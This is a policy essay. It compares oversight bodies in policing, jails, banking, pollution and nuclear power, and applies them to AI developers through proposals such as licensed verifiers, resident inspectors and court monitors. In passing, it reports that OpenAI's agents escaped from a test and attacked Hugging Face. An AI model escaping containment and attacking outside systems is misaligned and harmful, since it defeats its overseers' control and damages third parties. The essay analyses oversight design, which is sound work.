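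Tisch dropped the 60-day rule on 1 March 2025. According to the CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*, the commissioner's rate of agreement in cases of this kind rose from 26% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. At a public hearing in April 2025, Carl Weisbrod, who sat on the city's charter revision commission, said the rate had been 80% under James O'Neill, an earlier commissioner (citymeetings.nyc's *Examining the fluctuation in Police Commissioner agreement with CCRB recommendations* (2025)). The board had no more power over discipline in 2025 than in 2024, so its influence depended mostly on who was commissioner. The duty to explain did little to restrain Caban and Donlon, who gave "too late" as the explanation in hundreds of cases.

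The board has more influence over the most serious cases, where its own lawyers can prosecute an officer before a police department judge. The department served charges in 86.3% of the cases where the board sought them. Even then, the commissioner can take a case back or overrule the verdict, and Truthout reported that Caban had stopped 54 officers' cases from going to trial.

A high rate of agreement also leaves out complaints that never reach the commissioner. In the year to June 2025, the board closed 1,479 complaints, more than a quarter of those it received, because it lacked the money to investigate them.

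### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given an outside body, the Oversight Board, limited power to overrule it. The board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and those decisions are binding. For example, Meta took down a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, and restored it when the board overturned the decision. The board's policy advice is not binding, but Meta has agreed to respond to it publicly, and a committee of the board tracks what the company does.

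*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security essay by a founding member of the board, describes these arrangements and recommends something similar for AI. It credits the tracking with making Meta more accountable but gives no figure for how often Meta takes the advice, so it's hard to compare the board with New York's.

Meta gave up very little by making the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts binding. Users post billions of items a day, so restoring one video has almost no effect on the company, whereas a binding decision on policy could have a large one. When Meta cut back its moderation, a board member publicly denounced the change, but the board couldn't reverse it. Meta is also the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

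An AI developer could make a similar offer without giving up much. For instance, it might let an evaluator decide whether a particular safety test was valid. This would be useful, but the developer would still control whether to release the model.

### Rikers Island

Rikers Island is New York City's main jail complex, and most of the people in it are awaiting trial. In 1974 a federal judge wrote that conditions in the city's jails would "shock the conscience of any citizen who knew of them". A later lawsuit over violence by officers ended in a consent decree in 2015, with Steve Martin as monitor.

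Martin's team reported for nine years, and the court issued further orders. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions across four of those orders, and found that violence was "demonstrably worse" than when the decree began. Judges often punish contempt with a fine, but the taxpayers who fund a city's jails also pay its fines. In May 2025 Swain instead ordered that an outside "remediation manager" take over.

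The judge chose Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons, on 27 January 2026 (Kaye, in *Federal judge appoints former Vermont DOC boss to take over Rikers Island*). Deml replaces the mayor as the main decision-maker on major jail operations, works alongside the city's correction commissioner and reports to the judge, according to Correctional News' *Federal Judge Names Nicholas Deml to Take Control of Rikers Island Operations*. His appointment came more than ten years after the decree and 14 months after the finding of contempt.

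In July, Deml published his first yearly plan, the Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026). It describes a housing unit full of smoke from fires that detainees had set, where an officer looked around and shrugged. In another unit, an officer unlocked a door without checking the one beyond it, and nearly 30 people fought with broomsticks and mop buckets. Both units involved in the fight were back to normal the next day, with no apparent change in practice. Across the city's jails, detainees set 130 fires and had 2,978 fights between January and May, or about 20 fights a day.

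Deml partly blames the number of bodies with a say in the jails, including the mayor's office, the city council, a city board, a state commission, the courts and the monitor. Each has authority over part of the work, but none is responsible for all of it. This is a useful warning for AI, where the number of evaluators, auditors and regulators is growing quickly.

The results so far are discouraging. The monitor had noticed a better attitude under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and his reform-minded correction commissioner. But in September the monitor told Swain that the department was "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency" (Kost 2026, *NYC jail reform seemed on track*). Weeks later he reported that it "remains in a state of crisis" (Kost 2026, *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board*), and in December he was still warning of danger (Lau 2026, *An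 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*).

The Marshall Project (2026) reported that at least 14 people died at Rikers in 2025. The city's jails had recorded nine deaths in 2026 by mid-November, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *At Final Board of Correction Hearing of the Year* (2026). That would be an improvement if it lasted, but the numbers are so small that the drop could be chance.

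Less than a year is too short to judge Deml, who expects compliance to take years. But his appointment shows a limit to replacing management. A new manager can change the decisions at the top, but the same officers still have to lock the doors. Contempt and replacement work best on an institution that could comply but won't, whereas New York's jails also seem not to know how.

The city may close Rikers before it is clear whether Deml can fix it. The law requires closure by August 2027, and officials are moving ahead with plans for new jails (Anderson 2026, *New York City unveils a bold plan to move its jails*). But the city was holding about 6,600 people in November, and the new jails will have room for just over 4,000.

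### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors can order a bank to change without going to a judge, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made little use of that power. Federal Reserve staff had found serious weaknesses long before the bank failed in March 2023.

The bank had made itself vulnerable to rising interest rates, and it depended on large deposits that customers could withdraw at any moment. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed deficiencies in how it managed interest rate risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review. They issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they had done so.

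Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted sooner on the danger of withdrawals. On 2 November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its ability to pay depositors, two of which called for immediate attention. They continued to rate this part of the bank's management as satisfactory, and all six findings were still open 16 months later, when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the next day, and California's regulator closed it.

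Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No written policy required either. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, had recently taken charge of supervision and was partly blaming his predecessor's policies, which is a reason for some caution about his explanation. But the basic timeline does not depend on Barr. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) also found that supervisors had identified various problems but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

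Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered a different explanation, that supervisors had been "plenty assertive" about the wrong risks. The 31 open findings give this some support, since seven concerned interest rates or the ability to pay depositors, while about 13 concerned computer systems and data. Both explanations could be right, because a bank with that many open findings may well treat each one as routine, including the few that could destroy it.

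### More inspections in Gujarat

If findings have too little effect, a regulator could try producing more of them. The researchers who reformed Gujarat's pollution audits tested this with the same state regulator. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator's staff also had to assign the extra visits at random, instead of choosing which plants to visit.

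Plants in this group were twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But they were no more likely to be penalized, and they complied only slightly better than the others.

Duflo and colleagues argue that a general lack of penalties was not the reason, because the regulator often punished extreme violators. The extra visits mostly went to other plants. Left to itself, the regulator inspected about half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest as often as ten times a year. The researchers modeled these choices and estimated that an inspection the regulator had chosen cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

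This figure comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It fits the audit reform, where mainly the dirtiest plants had reason to fear closure or a power cut. Greenstone (2013) reports that weaker penalties did little to reduce pollution. An inspector who finds a plant slightly over the limit therefore causes it little trouble.

The same could easily happen with AI evaluations. If a developer changes its plans only when a finding is alarming, doubling the number of tests will mostly add moderate findings that nobody acts on. Evaluators would do better to concentrate on the systems that worry them most, if they know enough to choose. The regulator in Gujarat still had poor information about which plants were dirty, and the model suggests that better monitoring would have cut emissions.

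### When a fine deters

A fine discourages a violation when the chance of having to pay it, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from the violation:

chance of detection × fine > gain

Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year could gain $50 million by skipping the safety tests that the law requires and releasing a model a few weeks early. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the authorities will find out and fine it.

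California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. With a 20% chance of being fined, the expected cost is $200,000, while the gain is $50 million. Better detection wouldn't make this fine a deterrent, because a developer that was certain to pay it would still come out $49 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. Its expected cost would be $60 million, just enough to exceed the gain.

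| Fine | Expected cost at 20% detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, repeat violation) | $600,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $250 million | $50 million | 20% |
| $300 million (3% of revenue) | $60 million | About 17% |

The expected EU fine only narrowly exceeds the gain from early release. If the European Commission imposed half the maximum, the expected cost would drop to $30 million and the early release would be profitable. Delay also weakens the fine, because a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat $60 million due in five years as about $37 million today.

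The calculation leaves out some costs that a real company would consider. A scandal could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and the Commission could restrict sales of the model in the EU, which might cost more than the fine. Small fines may therefore matter more than the table indicates, because they come with an official statement that the company broke the law. But a company may underestimate its chance of being caught, or release early because it fears losing a race rather than because it has calculated the gain.

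The formula also compares the fine only with the company's gain and leaves out the harm to everyone else. If an early release had a small chance of causing tens of billions of dollars in damage, a $300 million fine would be far too low, and the company might not survive to pay a larger one. That is a good reason to give someone the power to stop the release beforehand.

### Who can stop a release

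None of the published terms for METR, Accenture, Apollo Research or Transluce gives the evaluator a say in whether a model is released, so their findings are only advice, however good their access is.

The White House accord doesn't change this, because it sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. The Federal Trade Commission could at most pursue a company after it breaks a promise.

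The people with the clearest power to stop a release work for the developers or sit on their boards. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it does not publish its decisions, and the *Just Security* essay criticizes it for not preventing the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. Until February 2026, Anthropic's own policy promised that it would not train or release models without adequate safeguards. The company largely removed that promise, and its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic may have been right about the competition, but a developer isn't really subject to a consequence it can cancel when that consequence becomes too burdensome.

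The US government has shown it can hurt an AI developer. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators saw this as political retaliation. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and no overseer had found them unsafe. The government has no general power to license new models, so it could only pressure a company or refuse to buy from it.

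California's lawsuit against OpenAI might end in a court order or settlement that restricts how the company tests its models, with a monitor to check compliance and contempt penalties if the company disobeys. That would be the first arrangement of its kind for a frontier developer. However, developers release new models every few months, and court oversight can take much longer. It took 16 months to get from an investigation of Seattle's police to a settlement, and nine years to get from a decree covering New York's jails to a finding of contempt.

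The European Commission has the most direct power, since it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It doesn't approve models in advance, so it would normally act after a release, and it is unclear whether its power covers internal models. Stopping the release of OpenAI's agents would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test. Preventing the attack would have required stopping the test, which no outsider had the power to do.

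## Proposed oversight bodies for AI developers, compared

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or internal use of an AI model. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it probably couldn't have been used to stop the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But no US official clearly has even this limited power today.

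The bill relies on government-licensed private auditors. Other proposals would instead extend the contracts that METR and similar non-profits have now, station government inspectors inside the companies, or have a court appoint a monitor. All of these copy arrangements from other fields, but AI developers differ from police departments and banks in important ways.

### How AI developers differ from police and banks

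**There are very few large AI developers.** The United States has thousands of police departments and banks, but the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules apply only to a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, spoke of a "handful of companies" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Having so few companies makes oversight easier because an overseer can know each one well, but it also makes private auditors more dependent on their clients. If three audit firms shared six developers equally, a firm that lost one client would lose half its income. In Gujarat, an audit team with the maximum of 15 plants would lose only about 7% of its income if it lost one.

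An AI developer may release several models in the time it takes to negotiate a consent decree. This makes oversight harder, especially if the rules name particular tests. A small advantage is that an evaluator that stays for two years can check its predictions against many releases.

The worst harm from AI may happen only once, so researchers can't count catastrophes before and after a reform as they can with police killings. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and good oversight would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 55% without oversight and 74% with it, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the oversight worked. Nuclear regulators, who have the same problem, study near misses and estimate how close each incident came to damaging a reactor's core. AI developers already have near misses that could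 be studied. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, whereas California requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured.

**Few outsiders have the expertise to oversee AI developers.** According to an essay in Fortune (2026), the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. Many US nuclear inspectors learned about reactors in the navy, so the nuclear regulator doesn't have to recruit them from the companies it inspects. AI has no equivalent source of independent experts, although government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute may become one.

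AI developers' secrets are very valuable. Police departments have few trade secrets, but banks have many, and bank examiners see them every day. Federal employees who leak trade secrets they learned at work commit a crime. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to publishing findings than to letting inspectors in, though a training method that fits on one page is easier to steal than a bank's loan book.

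**The government is also a customer.** A government that wants the best models for its own use has a reason not to slow their development. It may also use safety powers to punish a company that refuses its terms. The FRONTIER Act does not fully address this conflict. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and a developer could delay its public report on a model it supplies confidentially for national security reasons. Police oversight has a milder version of this conflict, since a city that pays for a monitor also runs the police department.

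**AI developers work across borders.** An American inspector has no authority to enter a Chinese developer's office, and companies can argue that strict rules at home help their foreign rivals. Threatening to cut off market access can help, as it did with Chinese audit firms, but it works less well for models that anyone can download.

Only one of the seven differences, the small number of companies, clearly helps oversight, and even that has drawbacks. The nuclear industry seems a closer comparison than the police, because it also has few sites, rare but enormous harms, and technical work that outsiders struggle to judge.

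### Non-profit evaluators under contract

METR's team at Anthropic is the most developed example. If other developers made similar agreements, each might have several such teams with different specialities.

Third-party evaluation has given outsiders deeper access to AI developers, and more quickly, than any other proposed form of oversight. METR's publication rights at OpenAI improved greatly within five months, which is faster than any legislature works. Evaluators can also drop a test the same week they learn that models recognise it.

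Funding is less of an obstacle than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier models, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At the same rate, 20 evaluators in each of six developers would cost about $56 million a year, and METR alone raised commitments of $71 million in six months. Finding 120 people who can judge a training run would probably be harder than paying them. The money isn't spread evenly, though, and Tech Policy Press warned that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. AVERI, unlike METR, accepts donations from developers' current non-executive employees.

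The main objection is still that the company can end the contract, and is most likely to want to when the evaluators have found something serious. A contract also doesn't cover companies that never sign one.

### Private auditors with a government licence

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The verifier would have a legal right of access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally.

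At least every six months, the verifier would send a report simultaneously to the company and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems found, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is enough. The company would then publish the report with redactions, and federal or state law officers could ask the Under Secretary to review any that seemed too broad. The company could have to pay up to $1 million a day if it refused access or skipped one of its steps.

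If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, a provisional order could then suspend the model for up to 45 days and a final order for up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

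These terms are much stronger than those any evaluator has now. The duty to respond matters most, because few evaluation findings have drawn an adequate public response.

The standard is weaker than the procedure. A verifier would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. Few aircraft or reactor regulators would accept that trade. The company's own staff will also usually be best placed to argue that the benefits are large.

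The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, a provision aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one set of rules, but if a later administration neglected the federal system, states could not easily step in.

The bill has not become law. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it became law, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable licence was issued.

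### The argument over who picks the auditor

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, argues that perfect rules fixed in law won't work, but that competing verifiers answerable to the government will. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Private firms can also pay more than a government agency and change their methods without a vote.

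*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers who certify them. Competition among verifiers would then improve whatever developers want, which may be a quick and friendly report more than a thorough one. The false reports in Gujarat are strong evidence for this objection, since the auditors there were also licensed.

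The FRONTIER Act contains some safeguards on verifiers. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and can order another assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company ignored the warning. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing. Congress's auditors would also report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

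But the extra checks are optional, unlike the random re-checks in Gujarat, and losing a licence after a catastrophe is a late punishment. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would owe the victims nothing. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small firm could survive a claim for billions of dollars and few would enter the business without protection. But under this bill, a verifier would have little financial reason to be accurate and would still have one to please its client.

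The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a company would lose its own money. The Institute explains elsewhere that insurers benefit when customers become safer, because they can offer cheaper cover and pay fewer claims. American nuclear plants have had to carry insurance since the 1950s, and their insurers inspect them.

Insurers may not be ready to oversee AI developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they can't set a sensible price. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. The paper is mainly about businesses that use AI.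 A law could force the few developers to open their records to insurers, which would solve some of the information problem. But insurers would still lack a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and enough capital to cover the worst ones. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability partly because insurers didn't have enough capital to cover the worst accidents.

A simpler fix would be to follow Gujarat's model. The Under Secretary could assign each developer a verifier for several years and pay the verifier from a fee charged to all developers. The FRONTIER Act already includes a registration fee, so this would need little new administration. Other proposals go the opposite way. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's plan would have developers retain their own auditors without a licensing system, while Anthropic's would have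 a federal centre set the safety outcomes. Fathom has an interest in promoting licences, but its criticism of OpenAI's plan seems right.

Some industry critics think even the licensed version goes too far. One, writing in the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. By contrast, Jim Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act's oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks.

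### California and Connecticut

An early version of California's SB 813, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have given a company civil immunity for harm its AI caused if the company held a certificate from a private body. Later drafts reduced the immunity to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, and then dropped the presumption.

A much weaker version of California's SB 813 is now law, although the Institute for Law & AI's essay describes the bill as having failed. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, the state must publish criteria for recognising expert verifiers, but nobody has to hire one. The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets verifiers accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess,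 as long as it doesn't depend on the result. In court, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department will approve up to five verifiers from October 2027. The pilot will end in March 2031. Developers can use a verifier's certificate as evidence when someone sues over an injury or property damage of the kind it covers, but not when the state brings the case. They also cannot use it if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored its corrections.

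These limits are sensible because a certificate can mislead people about what was checked. Raji and colleagues describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy using a testing method it credited to the ACLU, although much of the criticism of the company was about how it had collected people's photographs.

Connecticut's pilot may not produce much evidence. The department has to run it with whatever money is available, and its evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the start. If few developers take part, it will be hard to tell whether verification failed or the reward was too small. Critics worry most about developers choosing their own verifiers, and neither state will test an alternative, because both would let developers choose.

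### Resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, began basing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme to every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating plant.

Resident inspectors typically start the day by reading the overnight logs, visiting the control room and sitting in on the plant's planning meeting. Then they might watch a pump test or a repair. They also read the plant's own list of problems to see whether managers are fixing the important ones. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as fire protection.

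Federal rules give the inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, along with rent-free office space on site. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. These rules show how a law can define "employee-like access", and the ban on warnings would be just as useful at an AI developer.

Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC usually publishes their findings every quarter and grades each by its importance to safety, from green for the least serious to red for the most serious. It withholds most details of security weaknesses. The plants pay for all this through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors.

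There is little evidence on whether resident inspectors prevent accidents. Every American nuclear plant has had them for over 40 years, so there are no plants without them to compare, and the industry also changed its training and management after Three Mile Island. In a 1989 paper, the economist Jonathan Feinstein studied more than 1,000 NRC inspections and estimated that some inspectors were much better than others at detecting violations. This suggests that the benefit of having an inspector depends heavily on the inspector's skill.

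The failures are easier to document than the successes. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after allegations that control room operators were sleeping on duty, which the inspectors based there had apparently missed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the damage. The agency's own inspector general had reported that it let the plant keep running partly to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Stationing inspectors at the plant didn't prevent this, and the deference came from officials well above them.

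No bill before Congress closely follows this design. The closest is a 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testing finished models would miss much of what a resident inspector sees.

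A government might put five or six inspectors in each large AI developer, with the right to open any log, attend incident meetings and speak to anyone in private. The main advantage is that the company couldn't send them away. They could also follow up a rumour the same day, which a six-monthly audit can't do, and they would see tests of internal models as they ran.

Hiring would be the hardest part, since the government can't match the developers' pay. Congress has partly solved this for bank supervisors by letting their agencies set their own salaries, and it could do the same here. Rotating inspectors between companies would also be awkward, because an inspector who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would take some of OpenAI's secrets along, and both companies would object. Political interference is a further danger. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broad overhaul of the NRC's rules,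 and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. An AI agency would attract at least as much political attention.

### A court settlement with a monitor

The remaining design could come from a settlement of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, if a judge approved it. The settlement might require OpenAI to test its agents on isolated networks, keep complete logs and report every escape within a day. The judge would appoint a monitor, paid by OpenAI, to sample the logs and file reports in court, with the sensitive parts under seal.

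The court order is attractive because neither OpenAI nor a new attorney general could end it without the judge's agreement. Goh's study of police killings suggests that consent decrees work better with a monitor.

A settlement would bind only one company, and only after it had been sued. It would deal mainly with the conduct that led to the lawsuit, and the next danger may be different. The judge would also have to rule on technical disputes with little help except from the parties and the monitor. Courts have ruled on similar disputes about police tactics, but slowly. A settlement with one developer could still influence the others, because they would see what a court considers reasonable.

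### The four designs side by side

The column on licensed auditors follows the FRONTIER Act, and the one on resident inspectors assumes that an AI agency would copy the NRC.

| | Non-profit under contract | Licensed private auditor | Resident government inspectors | Court settlement and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deep, but the company sets the limits | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Same as an employee | Whatever the order lists |
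| Power to compel evidence | None | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Agency orders and fines | Judge's order, then contempt |
| Funding | Donations or the company | The company pays an auditor it chose | Fees paid to the agency | The company, on terms the judge approves |
| Exposure to capture | High, through access and social ties | High, through fear of losing a client | Medium, through shared outlook and later jobs | Medium, since monitors want future work |
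| Standards | Company's framework and evaluator's judgment | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Agency's rules | Terms of the settlement |
| Publication | Depends on the contract | Redacted report within 30 days | Regular public reports, security details withheld | Court filings, partly sealed |
| Consequences | Bad publicity | Fines, or suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Fines or a shutdown order | Contempt penalties and longer oversight |
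| Survival of political change | Good, but the company can end it | Weak, since one appointed official runs it | Fair, since the law stays but leaders and budgets change | Good, since a judge must agree to end it |

The ratings for capture and political survival are judgments, and a well-written law could improve them. Court orders have survived political change best in policing, but they are the slowest arrangement to start. Private contracts are the quickest to start but also the easiest to cancel. The two arrangements could run together, and a developer that already had METR working inside it would find it harder to argue that a monitor or inspector was impossible.

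### Whether early mandates would entrench weak methods

Early mandates, like a standards board, could lock in immature methods. Auditors might build businesses on the first official tests and resist better ones. A reassuring certificate could also make officials less alert than they would be without one.

Nuclear regulation offers some support for this. The NRC developed its licensing rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and companies with other designs have complained for decades that the rules don't fit.

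The FRONTIER Act names no tests, and would have the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. But it would also set a 180-day deadline for minimum assessment requirements, and those will reflect what evaluators can do in 2027. The rules for inspectors are less likely to become outdated, because a right to read logs and talk to staff remains useful when tests change. The NRC's access rules, for example, would need little rewriting for a new kind of reactor.

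Delaying a mandate also limits what evaluators can learn. They find out which methods are weak by using them inside companies, and without a mandate they can do that only at companies that let them in.
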